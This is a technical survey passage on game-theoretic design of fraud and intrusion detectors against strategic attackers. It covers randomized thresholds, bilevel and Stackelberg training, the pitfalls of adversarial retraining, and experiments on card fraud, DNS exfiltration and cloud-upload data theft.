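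The weights follow from the attacker's indifference. If the attacker is willing to use two neighbouring levels of attack, the extra reward from the higher one must equal the extra expected penalty. The threshold that separates them therefore gets a probability of

(difference in reward) / (detection cost).

In the paper's main numerical example, a user can access a valuable target up to 100 times. Honest users' access counts follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 20. One user in five is an attacker, who earns 1 per access and loses 120 if detected. The defender loses 140 for each false alarm. Each threshold in the mix gets a weight of 1/120. The rest of the equilibrium can be worked out from the theorem. The detector never flags a user with 23 or fewer accesses, and each further access adds 1/120 to the detection probability. The attacker's expected payoff is therefore 23 for any number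 of accesses from 23 to 100. The detector flags about 0.45% of honest users.

To limit the attacker to 23 accesses with a fixed threshold, the defender would have to flag everyone who makes 24 or more, including about 19% of honest users. A fixed threshold that flagged only 0.6% of honest users would let the attacker make 30 accesses.

Even at 100 accesses, the detection probability is only 64%, although honest users almost never make that many. The defender could flag every user who does and catch almost no honest ones, but it would gain little, because the attacker already does no better at 100 accesses than at 23. The attacker hides among the busiest honest users. It is about 4.7 times as likely as an honest user to make any given number of accesses above 23, which is just low enough that the defender gains nothing by flagging that number more often.

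This is a Nash equilibrium of a game equivalent to a zero-sum one, so the same strategy also gives the defender its best guaranteed payoff, and the defender can announce it without loss. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who follows a fixed script. It assumes that the attacker keeps the reward when detected and that the defender gains whatever the attacker loses from detection.

The same paper shows how publishing a detector can reduce the value of a new feature. In one experiment, the defender starts tracking failed connections as well as visits to a valuable server. It does much better while the attacker doesn't know about the second feature. Once the attacker knows, the defender still does better than with one feature, but by much less. A defender deciding whether to pay for a feature should therefore value it as if attackers already knew about it, unless the defender can keep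 it secret.

### Several kinds of attacker

*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* drops the assumption that the attacker keeps its reward, and lets the defender be unsure which type of attacker it faces. The solution is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each type does the best it can and the defender does the best it can on average, given how likely it thinks each type is. The defender chooses one number for each type, the profit *G* that it will let that type make. In the notation used here, the detection probability that holds an attacker to *G* is

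*p* = (*g* − *c* − *G*) / (*g* + *d*),

or zero if this is negative. With *G* = 0 it is the deterrence threshold. In the earlier example, letting the attacker make $3 on a request lowers the required detection probability for a bold request from 0.45 to 0.30. The detector can then ignore mild requests, which earn at most $2 after costs. If there are several types, the defender calculates *p* for each one and uses the highest.

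To apply the rule, the defender draws a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and flags the request if its *p* is at least that number. For any fixed choice of allowed profits, the detectors defined by the possible draws have a VC dimension of 1. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Given two requests with different values of *p*, these detectors can flag both, neither, or only the one with the higher *p*, but never only the one with the lower *p*.

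Without strategic attackers, the best detector could be an arbitrarily complicated function of the features. Strategic attackers simplify the problem because they choose requests according to their payoffs. But the defender has to know those payoffs, so the difficulty becomes estimating what attackers earn rather than learning what attacks look like.

The paper illustrates this with a dataset of 284,807 European card transactions. It keeps the honest transactions but replaces the recorded frauds with a modelled strategic attacker, who gains the transaction amount if undetected and loses nothing if detected. Because the attacker pays nothing per request or per detection, only certain detection would deter it, so the bank must let it make some profit. The equilibrium flags a €700 transaction about 90% of the time if blocking an honest transaction costs the bank 0.6% of its value, and about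 10% of the time if it costs 7.4%. By the formula above, the attacker's expected gain is about €70 in the first case and €630 in the second.

The order of moves makes little difference here either. According to the paper, a defender who committed first would also choose a strategy with the best guaranteed payoff, because whatever one side gains the other loses, except for false alarms.

### A fixed limit on false alarms

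Many services set a maximum false positive rate and want the highest detection rate within it, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson approach. Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022) studied it in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, where an attacker alters a user's messages before they reach the detector. The attacker wants to avoid detection but faces a larger penalty the further it moves the messages from their original distribution.

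They call their first detector passive because it runs the standard test as if nobody had altered anything. They model this as a Stackelberg game with the attacker as leader, although the defender usually leads in security games. But the passive detector uses the same rule whatever the attacker does, so the solution is the attacker's best response to a standard test. It shows what a defender loses by ignoring evasion, but it does not give the defender an optimal commitment.

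The attacker first cuts the probability of every message that would trigger a flag, multiplying it by

*k* = exp(−1/*λ*),

where *λ* is the price of distortion. It then scales the probabilities of all messages up by one common factor, so that they again add up to 1. If the detector would catch a share *D* of unaltered malicious messages, it now catches

*Dk* / (1 − *D* + *Dk*).

A detection rate of 80% falls to about 60% at *λ* = 1, to 35% at 0.5, and to 3% at 0.2.

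Hu and colleagues' proactive detector accounts for possible tampering and uses Bayes' rule to judge each message. The solution is a perfect Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each side responds optimally to the other and the detector's beliefs are consistent with the attacker's strategy. The attacker makes some normal and abnormal messages so alike that the detector expects to do equally well by flagging them or letting them pass. They found that the proactive detector did better than the passive one, but worse than a standard test with no attacker.

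They tested both on records from a 1998 simulation of a US Air Force network, using login failure as the only signal. About 97% of logins in the intrusions failed, compared with 29% in normal traffic. Nearly half of the selected connections were intrusions, far more than most services face, so the test is weak evidence of performance when attackers are rare. Neither version has the defender commit first, and the model has no separate penalty for being flagged.

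### Waiting for a lenient draw

An attacker might defeat a random detector by retrying until the detector draws a lenient threshold, an objection Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) make in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If a detector catches a request with probability 0.45 and makes a new draw each time, it catches three identical requests in a row only 9% of the time. A detector that always gave the same answer would catch either all three or none.

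They tested the idea on an image classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of each image. When the attacker could resubmit an image many times, the classifier was less robust with fresh noise each time than with fixed noise. Their argument assumes that queries are cheap and not risky, which is often untrue when the attacker pays for each detection. In the earlier example, an attacker who retries a bold request until it passes needs 1.8 tries on average. The tries cost $1.82 and the flags cost $8.18, which cancels the $10 gain. If flags were free, the same attacker would make $8.18.

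Lucas and colleagues also argue that the defences they studied did not get their robustness from randomness, and recommend avoiding it where possible. In two of the three defences, fixing the noise made little difference against a standard attack. In the third, it cut accuracy under attack from 88% to 67%, though alternating between three noise patterns restored it. These defences used randomness to blur small changes to an image, whereas the defender in the threshold game uses it because a published fixed threshold would let the attacker know which attacks are safe.

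The defender's mix deters attackers less when each draw of the threshold lasts for the life of an account. Suppose the defender keeps to the 42% mix but draws a threshold once for each account and closes the account at the first flag. An attacker who sends only one mild request still loses 17 cents on average. But if the first request gets through, the account is more likely to be on the lenient threshold, which never catches mild requests. An attacker who plans two requests per account therefore makes 20 cents on average, and one who plans a hundred makes about $113. To deter an attacker who plans a hundred, the defender would have to put 96% of accounts on the tough threshold, which would lose almost all of the reduction in false alarms.

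Drawing one threshold for all accounts each day has a similar weakness, since what the attacker learns from one account applies to the rest. Five bold test requests bring an average of one flag on a lenient day and four on a tough day. At the 42% mix, these tests break even on average, so the attacker can test for free, then make $5 on each further bold request on lenient days and stop on tough ones. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) gives the general result: if the attacker sees the draw before acting, a random mix can't do better for the defender than the best fixed choice. Daily draws also produce ten times as many false alarms on tough days as on lenient ones, which is awkward if people have to review them.

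A new draw for every request avoids this problem, because the attacker learns nothing about the next draw from one result. It is the best of the three if the attacker's penalty for each flag is large. If the penalty is small and the attacker can resubmit the same file, the defender could derive the draw from the file's content and a secret key, so that identical files always meet the same threshold. The attacker could still get a new draw by altering the file slightly, so this only helps if the detector recognises near-copies.

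The defender can also make repeated requests risky for the attacker by combining evidence across them. When Hu and colleagues let their detectors observe a user repeatedly, both approached perfect accuracy as messages accumulated, despite the distortion. The passive detector took longer to reach a high detection rate, while the proactive one took longer to reduce false alarms. Combining evidence requires linking the messages to one user, which an attacker can prevent by using many accounts.

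### Commitments that rest on a tie

The 42% mix makes the attacker exactly indifferent between a bold attack and no attack. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) show in *Pure or Unstable* that this is typical. They call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the leader has a single optimal commitment, which is either a stable fixed choice or an unstable random mix.

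In the two-threshold example, the defender's payoff changes at a constant rate as it uses the tough threshold more often, as long as the attacker's response stays the same. The best share of the tough threshold must therefore be 0%, 100%, or a point where the attacker's response changes, and the attacker is indifferent at such a point. If an indifferent attacker chooses the response that is worse for the defender, the harm is usually not negligible. Bulinski and colleagues show that when the payoffs of the leader (here, the defender) range widely, the leader's optimal mix is unlikely to leave only a small amount at stake in how the tie is broken.

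Zero-sum games are an exception, because responses that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. The same reasoning applies to the game studied by Dritsoula and colleagues and to the version with several types of attacker, since both are equivalent to zero-sum games. It doesn't apply to the model of Lisý and colleagues, in which the defender gains nothing from the attacker's penalty, as with most account bans.

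Moving slightly past the tie is enough against an attacker who calculates perfectly. But at 42%, a bold request loses only 4 cents on average, so an attacker who slightly underestimates the risk will still send it. To make both kinds of attack lose at least $1, the defender must use the tough threshold about 58% of the time, which raises the false positive rate from 0.48% to 0.62%.

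## Computing the equilibrium and training a detector for it

In the examples so far, the defender had only one or two numbers to choose. A trained detector may have thousands of parameters, and an attacker may be able to alter a request in as many ways. The defender's problem is then to choose the parameters *θ* that minimise

false-alarm loss(*θ*) + attack loss(*θ*, *a*(*θ*)),

where *a*(*θ*) is the attacker's best response to *θ*, which may be not to attack. Mathematicians call this bilevel optimisation, because one optimisation problem sits inside another. To judge a single candidate detector, the defender must first work out what the attacker would do against it. Ordinary training avoids this by replacing *a*(*θ*) with a fixed set of recorded attacks.

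### A detector with one parameter

Suppose the detector has one parameter, its sensitivity *s*, and the attacker chooses how bold to make a request, from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1. The detector flags the request with probability *sx*. (The defender could arrange this by drawing a threshold uniformly between 0 and 1/*s* for each request and flagging anything bolder.) An undetected request earns *Gx*, so the attacker's expected profit is

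(1 − *sx*)*Gx* − *c* − *dsx*.

Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives the best boldness, when it lies between 0 and 1:

*x* = 1/(2*s*) − *d*/(2*G*).

A higher detection cost *d* makes the attacker's best request less bold. The request cost *c* doesn't affect the best boldness, because the attacker pays it however bold the request is, but it does affect whether the attacker sends the request at all. With *G* = $10, *d* = $20 and *s* = 0.3, the best boldness is 0.67 and the profit before the request cost is $1.33, so the attacker gives up once *c* exceeds $1.33. Raising *d* to $25 lowers the best boldness to 0.42.

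The request cost also determines how sensitive the detector must be to deter every attack. If requests are free, the attacker can still profit from a mild enough request until *s* reaches 0.5. If each request costs $1, mild requests earn too little to cover that $1, and a sensitivity of about 0.32 is enough. Just below that level, the attacker still prefers a boldness of 0.56, so attacks stop abruptly as *s* rises instead of gradually fading away.

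Now suppose an undetected request does $10 × *x* of harm and false alarms cost the defender $25 × *s*². With *c* = $1, the results are as follows.

| Sensitivity | Boldness | Chance of detection | Attacker's profit | Expected harm | False alarms | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | $9.00 | $10.00 | $0 | $10.00 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 20% | $3.00 | $8.00 | $1.00 | $9.00 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 25% | $1.50 | $7.50 | $1.56 | $9.06 |
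| 0.3 | 0.67 | 20% | $0.33 | $5.33 | $2.25 | $7.58 |
| 0.321 | no attack | – | $0 | $0 | $2.58 | $2.58 |
| 0.5 | no attack | – | $0 | $0 | $6.25 | $6.25 |

A defender who trains on recorded attacks of boldness 1 chooses a sensitivity of 0.2 and loses $9. Raising the sensitivity to 0.321 would end the attacks and cut the loss to $2.58. The defender doesn't do this because, against the recorded attacks, the increase would prevent only another $1.21 of harm and add $1.58 in false alarms.

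The detection rate is misleading too. As sensitivity rises from 0.25 to 0.3, it falls from 25% to 20%, because the attacker becomes milder faster than the detector becomes stricter. A defender who compared the two settings by the share of attacks caught would keep the worse one. Similarly, Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* that in a security game against poachers, a ranger who predicts the location of elephants more accurately can end up with a worse patrol.

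If requests were free, the defender's best sensitivity would be about 0.45. The defender would tolerate a very mild attack and lose $6.12. The $1 request cost therefore saves the defender about $3.50, before counting what it costs honest users.

### Retraining on the latest attacks

Defenders usually prepare a detector for an attacker by training it, finding the attacks that work best against it, retraining it on those attacks, and repeating the process. Each side always responds to the other's last move.

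In the example, the defender trains on attacks of boldness 1 and chooses a sensitivity of 0.2. The attacker's best response is still a boldness of 1, so retraining gives the same detector, with a loss of $9, and the procedure stops.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on models that change the data they are meant to predict. It calls a model stable if it is the best one for the data it causes, and optimal if no other model would do better when each is scored on the data it causes. A sensitivity of 0.2 is stable and 0.321 is optimal. When the data respond smoothly to the model, repeated retraining can usually find a stable model quickly. It is sure to find the optimal one only if the loss is convex once it includes that response, which is a much stronger condition.

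Retraining on recent traffic would also lead the defender away from the optimal detector. At a sensitivity of 0.321 there are no attacks, so the defender would find only false alarms and lower the sensitivity to zero, and the attacks would return. To keep the benefit of moving first, the defender has to keep the sensitivity at 0.321 even though it looks wasteful on recent data.

Retraining may never settle on one sensitivity. If false alarms cost $10 × *s*² instead, a defender who sees attacks of boldness 1 chooses a sensitivity of 0.5, which deters the attacker. The defender then sees no attacks and lowers the sensitivity to zero, and the attacks resume at full boldness. The defender's loss alternates between $2.50 and $10, while holding the sensitivity at 0.321 would lose $1.03 every round.

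Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that alternating training can fail to converge even in a zero-sum game with a linear classifier. Their attacker can shift every feature by up to a fixed amount. Suppose a feature averages +0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, and the attacker can shift it by 0.02. After the attack, the first class averages −0.01, so the retrained classifier reverses the weight it gives the feature. The attacker then pushes the other way, the first class averages +0.03, and the next classifier restores the original weight, so the cycle can repeat forever.

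They tested this on artificial data with about 2,000 such features and one that the attacker could not reverse, which predicted the correct label 70% of the time. Alternating training produced a classifier that was 100% accurate on unaltered data and 0% accurate under attack. Because the classifier was linear, they could write the attacker's best response as a formula and put it directly into the training objective. The resulting classifier ignored most of the reversible features and was 70% accurate with or without an attack.

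The theory assumes that the defender retrains fully in each round. In a further test on images of handwritten digits, the two methods did about equally well when the defender took only one small step per round, but alternating training got much worse with more steps. Practical training often uses small steps, so it may fail less badly than the theorem suggests.

Standard adversarial training replaces the number of errors, which is hard to optimise directly, with a smoother loss for both the defender and the attacker. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows that this substitution removes every guarantee about the trained classifier's robustness. It proposes a bilevel problem in which the defender and the attacker optimise different objectives.

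### Gradients through the best response

Most training methods adjust the parameters in small steps in whichever direction reduces the loss. A defender can still do this in a bilevel problem if the calculation includes the attacker's reaction. In the example, the derivative of the loss with respect to sensitivity becomes

direct effect of *s* + (effect of *x* on the loss) × (effect of *s* on *x*).

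At *s* = 0.3, the defender should raise the sensitivity, because the total effect on the loss is −22.8. The direct effect is +10.6. The indirect effect is −33.3, because greater sensitivity lowers the attacker's boldness at a rate of 5.6, and boldness raises the loss at a rate of 6. A defender who treated the attack as fixed would count only the direct effect and lower the sensitivity.

The defender can find the effect of *s* on *x* without a formula for the best response. At the attacker's optimum, the marginal profit from boldness is zero. A small rise in *s* makes it negative, so the attacker reduces *x* until marginal profit is zero again. In the example, marginal profit falls at a rate of 33.3 as *s* rises and at a rate of 6 as *x* rises, so *x* falls at a rate of 33.3/6, or about 5.6, as *s* rises. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial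 Training* (2022) generalizes this by replacing the two numbers with matrices of second derivatives.

These matrices become very large when the attacker can change many things. Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, instead simulate an attacker who improves the attack in many small steps, and differentiate through those steps in one of two ways. The forward method updates the derivative alongside the attack. It needs little memory, but its running time grows with the number of things the attacker can change. The backward method stores every step and then works back from the last one, which takes more memory but is much faster when the attacker can change many things. In one test, the attacker could alter about 36,000 numbers, and the backward method trained a linear model in just over two minutes.

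A gradient method may still find only a local solution. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) guarantees only that much for a leader who takes the follower's response into account. In the example, a defender who starts with a sensitivity below 0.25 ends up at 0.2. The attacker stays at full boldness in that range, so a small change in sensitivity does not affect the attack. A defender who starts just above 0.25 reaches the deterrence level. It is therefore worth running the method from several starting points, including some very strict detectors.

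The request cost does not affect the best boldness and so never appears in the derivative, which means the defender must separately check whether the attacker's best profit is above zero. At the sensitivity that just deters the attacker, there are two best responses, a boldness of 0.56 and no attack, but Naveiro and Ríos Insua's method assumes there is only one. The defender can smooth out the jump between these responses by training against many attackers with different request costs. If these costs are spread evenly between $0 and $2, about 67% of the attackers attack at a sensitivity of 0.3 and 32% at 0.35, so the loss changes gradually and its derivative includes the effect of deterrence.

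After training, the defender should measure the detector's exploitability by optimising a new attacker against it. At a sensitivity of 0.2, the attacker earns $3, compared with nothing at equilibrium, so the exploitability is $3. The detector could be this exploitable and still have a low loss on the attacks used in training.

### Stackelberg prediction games

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) applied the bilevel approach to spam filtering. The defender commits to a linear classifier, which scores each message by adding up weighted features, such as the words it contains. The sender sees the weights and alters the messages to lower their scores, but incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the original message and the altered one.

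With a single feature *v* and a weight *w*, the sender chooses the altered value *v*′ to minimise

*wv*′ + (*ρ*/2)(*v*′ − *v*)²,

where *ρ* is the price of distortion. The best choice is *v*′ = *v* − *w*/*ρ*, which lowers the score by *w*²/*ρ*. Doubling the weight therefore doubles the alteration and quadruples the fall in the score. An ordinary learning algorithm gives a large weight to any feature that separated spam from other mail in the past. An algorithm that anticipates the sender has a reason to avoid large weights, because they provoke larger changes.

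Brückner and Scheffer proved that the same holds with many features. The sender's best alteration always moves the message along the weight vector, and one equation per message gives the distance. The defender can add these equations to the training problem as constraints, which turns two nested optimisation problems into one. The proof assumes that the sender's loss is smooth and convex and that the sender can reach any combination of feature values, although a real email can contain only whole words.

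In the games they solved, the sender made about 32 word changes to each spam message at the lowest distortion penalty they tried, and fewer than two when the penalty was 256 times as high. The filters also outperformed ordinary ones on later email in most comparisons.

The single problem is still not convex, so standard solvers find only a local optimum. Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, even when both sides have linear objectives and constraints, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Part of the difficulty is that the attacker's best response can change abruptly when the attacker reaches a limit on its actions, as it does at full boldness in the one-parameter example.

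### The case with a global solution

There is an important exception. If both sides use squared loss and the detector is linear, the defender can find the global optimum. The attacker in this version has a target score in mind and pays *γ* times the squared distortion. Its best response moves the score to

(original score + *α* × target) / (1 + *α*),

where *α* is the sum of the squared weights divided by *γ*. Suppose that a malicious request originally scores 1, the attacker's target is 0, and *α* is 0.25. The altered request scores 0.8. If the defender doubles all the weights, the original score rises to 2 but *α* rises to 1, and the altered request scores 1. Doubling the weights again brings it back to 0.8.

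Bishop and colleagues published the first global method in 2020. It searched for the best achievable loss by repeatedly halving the range that could contain it. In later tests, this required solving about 30 semidefinite programs, convex problems that are slow to solve when there are many features. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) showed that solving one was enough, and then reduced that one to a simpler convex problem. This made the computation up to 20,000 times faster.

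A later change of variables turned the game into a search for the best point on a sphere. In *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026) solve this version by alternating between an unconstrained least-squares problem and a rescaling that puts the answer back on the sphere. The matrix in the least-squares problem never changes, so the algorithm does the time-consuming computation on it only once.

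On artificial data with 30,000 features and 15,000 examples, in which nearly all entries were zero, the new algorithm took 0.68 seconds. Wang and colleagues' convex method took 342 seconds, about 500 times as long, and the best earlier iterative method took 1.35 seconds. But with 90,000 examples, the earlier iterative method took 2.8 seconds and the new algorithm took 9.0. On data with few zeros, the new algorithm was only about twice as fast as the convex method.

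Wei and colleagues argue that their algorithm reaches a global optimum because it converges to a point that meets the first-order conditions. This argument is incomplete, since the worst point on a sphere can also meet those conditions. Their numerical results are more convincing, because the final loss was within 0.01% of the convex method's on three real datasets.

The assumptions that make this method fast also make it less realistic. Squared loss gives the attacker a target score and penalizes it equally for landing the same distance above or below that target. A real attacker wants to stay below the threshold and doesn't care by how much. The method also can't handle neural networks or other nonlinear detectors.

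### When the attacker has several best responses

Brückner and Scheffer make the pessimistic assumption about ties, but it makes no difference in their model because the squared distortion cost leaves the attacker with only one best set of feature values. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024) drops the distortion cost and the convexity assumption, so ties can occur. The attacker chooses how often each word appears in newly generated messages, and the defender prepares for the most harmful of the attacker's best choices.

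The proof that ties exist uses two settings of the attacker's parameters that generate the same message. Such a tie can't hurt the defender, but the tie at the deterrence level in the one-parameter example can. There, the defender loses nothing to attacks if the attacker stays away and about $4.60 if it attacks.

Benfield and colleagues look for a solution by solving a set of equations that any well-behaved local optimum must satisfy. This doesn't guarantee a global optimum, and their results depended heavily on where the search started. They got the most consistent results when the attacker started from real messages and modified them. They also had to limit how much data the attacker could generate, because an attacker who faces no penalty for changing its messages can produce training data that no longer resemble real attacks. Amounts equal to 5% or 7.5% of the recorded malicious messages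 worked best.

### Adding request and detection costs

Most of this research prices distortion. Brückner and Scheffer, Wei and colleagues, and Naveiro and Ríos Insua all charge the attacker for moving away from the original input, while Balcan and colleagues make changes free up to a limit and impossible beyond it. Distortion is a real cost for a spammer whose message stops selling anything once the suspicious words are gone. For an attacker whose main expenses are requests and lost accounts, the objective should instead be

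(1 − *p*)*g* − *dp* − *cn* − distortion cost,

where *n* is the total number of requests needed to carry out one malicious request, including cover requests.

A higher detection penalty makes the attacker willing to pay for more distortion. A flag costs the attacker *g* + *d*, so if the detection probability rises in proportion to the score, Brückner and Scheffer's *ρ* corresponds to the monetary cost of distortion divided by *g* + *d*. If the gain is $10 and the service raises the penalty from $20 to $50, *g* + *d* doubles, *ρ* halves, and the attacker distorts its requests twice as much. A defender who kept training with the old *ρ* would underestimate the evasion. The higher penalty encourages disguise for the same reason that it encouraged cover requests in the earlier example.

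The request cost affects how many requests the attacker sends and whether it attacks at all. Because *n* is a whole number, the defender can't differentiate with respect to it. The defender can simply find the attacker's best content for each of several values of *n*, subtract *cn* from each profit, and keep the most profitable plan. If even that plan loses money, the attacker sends nothing. A model with only a distortion cost usually leaves out the option of sending nothing, because a sender who can leave a message unaltered for free always sends it. A detector trained without that option may catch more attacks than it would with another setting, but the defender can't find a setting that would stop the attacker from sending them.

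## Experiments with detectors built for a strategic attacker

Training a detector for a strategic attacker requires a model of that attacker. If researchers then test the detector with the same model, a good result shows that the training worked, but not that the model was accurate.

*Adversarial Machine Learning for Detecting Malicious Behavior in Network Security* uses bilevel training to build a detector against the attacker who hides lookups on a URL reputation service among cover requests. The detector makes its decisions partly at random. The training algorithm finds an approximate solution, which may be only locally optimal.

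The honest traffic came from Trend Micro, and the thesis's own attack algorithm generated the attacks. The game-trained detector did better than the baseline, an anomaly detector that flags whatever looks unusual, at all three false positive rates (1%, 0.1% and 0.01%). The result at 0.01% matters most in practice because attackers are usually rare.

An anomaly detector normally learns from ordinary traffic alone, but the game-trained detector was also trained on attacks. Its advantage in the comparison could therefore come from having any attacks in its training data rather than from accounting for the attacker's response. Testing a detector trained once on a fixed set of the same attacks would separate the two explanations. The game-trained detector also caught attacks that were not in its training data, but the same algorithm had produced them, so an attacker who chose cover requests differently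 might still evade it.

### Data theft through DNS

DNS is the system that translates domain names into network addresses. Most networks let DNS queries out, so a thief can use them to carry stolen data. Petrova, Horak and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection*, trained a detector for this attacker. An action that escapes detection earns the attacker a reward *R*, so its expected payoff is

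(1 − *p*)*R*.

The attacker pays nothing per request or per detection and loses only the reward for each flagged action. The game is zero-sum, and the detector may flag at most 5% of benign events.

If the defender could see exactly what the attacker did, the earlier formula for a defender who allows the attacker some profit would give the solution. When both prices are zero and the allowed profit is *V*, the detector flags an action worth *R* with probability 1 − *V*/*R*, or never if *R* is below *V*. If *V* is 50, the detector flags an action worth 100 half the time and an action worth 200 three quarters of the time. The defender lowers *V* until the false positive rate reaches 5%.

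In practice, the attacker's activity mixes with that of honest users. Petrova and colleagues give the example of an infected computer whose owner and attacker both upload files to Dropbox in the same hour. The defender sees only the total, which could come from a busy owner alone or from a less active owner and an attacker. The defender therefore can't work out *R*, so it can't use the formula.

Petrova and colleagues trained a small neural network instead. In each round, they searched for the attacker's best action against the current network, then adjusted the network slightly to flag that action more often. A penalty kept the false positive rate near 5%. Each adjustment treated the attack as fixed, which moved the defender in the wrong direction in the earlier one-parameter example. It does no harm here because the game is zero-sum, so the defender's loss equals the attacker's payoff,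 and a small change from the attacker's best action leaves that payoff the same.

Training did not fully converge, because the attacker's payoff and the false positive rate kept moving in opposite directions. The researchers therefore saved networks during training and chose the best random mix of two. Suppose one network flags 4% of benign events and the attacker can earn 70 against it, while another flags 8% and the attacker can earn 50. If the second network is used a quarter of the time, the false positive rate is 5% and the attacker earns at most 65. It may earn less, because it must choose an action without knowing which network it will face.

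The researchers first checked the method on artificial data in which the defender could see the attacker's actions, so they could compare it with the formula. With 20 features, the attacker earned 6.5% more on average against the network than against the near-exact solution. A linear program that divided each feature into steps was already more than 15% worse with five features, because it could use only four steps per feature. When the defender couldn't see the actions, the networks' average false positive rate on new data ranged from 4.8% to 5.5%, so the 5% limit held only approximately.

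The test on real data used 20,000 anonymised DNS queries, grouped by domain in 20-second intervals. The detector's inputs were the total length of the queries in each group, their total entropy (a measure of how random the text looks) and the number of special symbols. The attacker's reward was length multiplied by entropy, a rough measure of the data taken. The baselines were four standard anomaly detectors. The researchers searched 30,000 random actions for the attacker's best response to each detector. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

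| Detector | Attacker's expected payoff | Reward if undetected | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-trained network | 58.75 | 146.69 | 60% |
| Principal component analysis | 85.83 | 167.17 | 49% |
| Isolation forest | 86.74 | 217.94 | 60% |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.38 | 188.22 | 54% |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 131.00 | 231.61 | 43% |

The attacker could expect to gain 46% more against the best standard detector than against the game-trained network. The isolation forest and the network caught their attackers equally often, but the attacker facing the forest tried to steal about 50% more. The network's advantage over the isolation forest therefore came entirely from pushing the attacker towards smaller thefts, which a comparison of detection rates would not have shown.

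Petrova and colleagues call the attacker's expected payoff the detector's exploitability. Subtracting the game's equilibrium value, which is unknown, would lower every figure by the same amount, so the network would still be at least 27 points less exploitable than any other detector.

Searching for a new attack against each detector makes this a better test than replaying old attacks. But the test attacker had the same payoff as the training attacker, and the standard detectors had never learned that payoff. Someone who needed to steal only a short password, for example, would have little reason to choose the actions the network had learned to discourage. The random search can also miss the attacker's best action, though 10,000 repeats against the network all gave payoffs between 58.37 and 58.75.

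The 5% limit on false alarms is also high. At that rate, a computer that queried one domain in every 20-second interval would cause 216 false alarms a day. The test set contained at most 5,000 benign events, too few to measure a rate of 0.01%.

### Insiders and outsiders

In an earlier game of data theft, the attacker differs between training and testing. Durkota, Lisý and colleagues, in *Optimal strategies for detecting data exfiltration by Internal and External Attackers*, used 12 weeks of upload records from 5,864 Google Drive users at a large enterprise and sorted the users into seven groups with similar habits. The defender sets a threshold on how much a user may upload in six hours, and can flag 1% of benign intervals on average. This amounts to about 235 false alarms a day if every user is counted in every interval.

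The attacker controls one user's computer and decides how much data to steal in each interval. It keeps whatever gets through and loses access the first time the detector flags it. Each interval of delay reduces the value of the data by 10%, so stealing 1 MB per interval without ever being caught is worth 10 MB in total. Requests carry no penalty, and the only penalty for detection is the loss of future thefts.

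An insider knows which group the user belongs to, while an outsider has to infer it by watching the user's uploads. Attackers also differ in whether they add the stolen data to the user's normal uploads or stop those uploads and use the whole allowance themselves.

A linear program finds the best thresholds against an insider in under a second. Finding them against an outsider is harder because the outsider learns during the attack and can change the size of its thefts. For this case, an algorithm that alternates between improving the defender's thresholds and the attacker's plan took up to two hours to get within 20% of the optimum.

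The table shows how many megabytes an insider can expect to take, after discounting for delay. In the first row, the defender allows every group the same false positive rate.

| Defender's thresholds | Insider who adds | Insider who replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Same false positive rate for every group | 12.31 | 65.32 |
| Best fixed thresholds | 5.03 | 33.58 |
| Random, built for an insider who adds | 3.56 | 26.58 |
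| Random, built for an insider who replaces | 5.91 | 23.71 |
| Random, built for an outsider who adds | 3.69 | 27.59 |

Most of the saving comes from deciding which groups should bear the false alarms. A uniform false-alarm rate gives the busiest users very high thresholds, so an attacker on one of their computers can take a lot of data. Choosing the best fixed threshold for each group cuts the loss by 49% against an insider who replaces normal uploads and by 59% against one who adds to them. Randomising then cuts the remaining loss by about 29%, which is the 30% saving mentioned earlier. It helps less against outsiders. Based on the upper limits on what they can take, the reduction is 17% if they replace normal uploads and 24% if they add to them.

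The last three rows show what happens when the defender prepares for the wrong attacker. Thresholds built for an insider who adds let an insider who replaces take 12% more than the best thresholds would. The opposite mistake lets the attacker take 66% more, which is worse than the result with the best fixed thresholds, so randomising for the wrong attacker can do more harm than not randomising. The extra data taken is nearly the same for the two mistakes, 2.9 MB and 2.4 MB, so a defender who is unsure should mainly consider which attacker is more likely.

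The same problem arises with outsiders. An outsider who adds can take at least 5.59 MB if the defender prepares for an insider who replaces, but at most 3.32 MB if the thresholds are built for that outsider. The outsider can therefore take at least 68% more under the wrong defence. Durkota and colleagues report a difference of up to 150%, which compares the upper limits for the two defences.

An outsider who adds its uploads to the user's normal ones starts with small thefts and takes more as it learns about the user. The best defence sets low thresholds for the two quietest groups, which contain 31% of users, and almost always catches the attacker there on its first theft. The researchers estimate that an outsider steals 7% to 12% less data because it doesn't know the user's group. For outsiders who replace normal uploads and face random thresholds, the limits on the estimate are too wide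 to show any difference.

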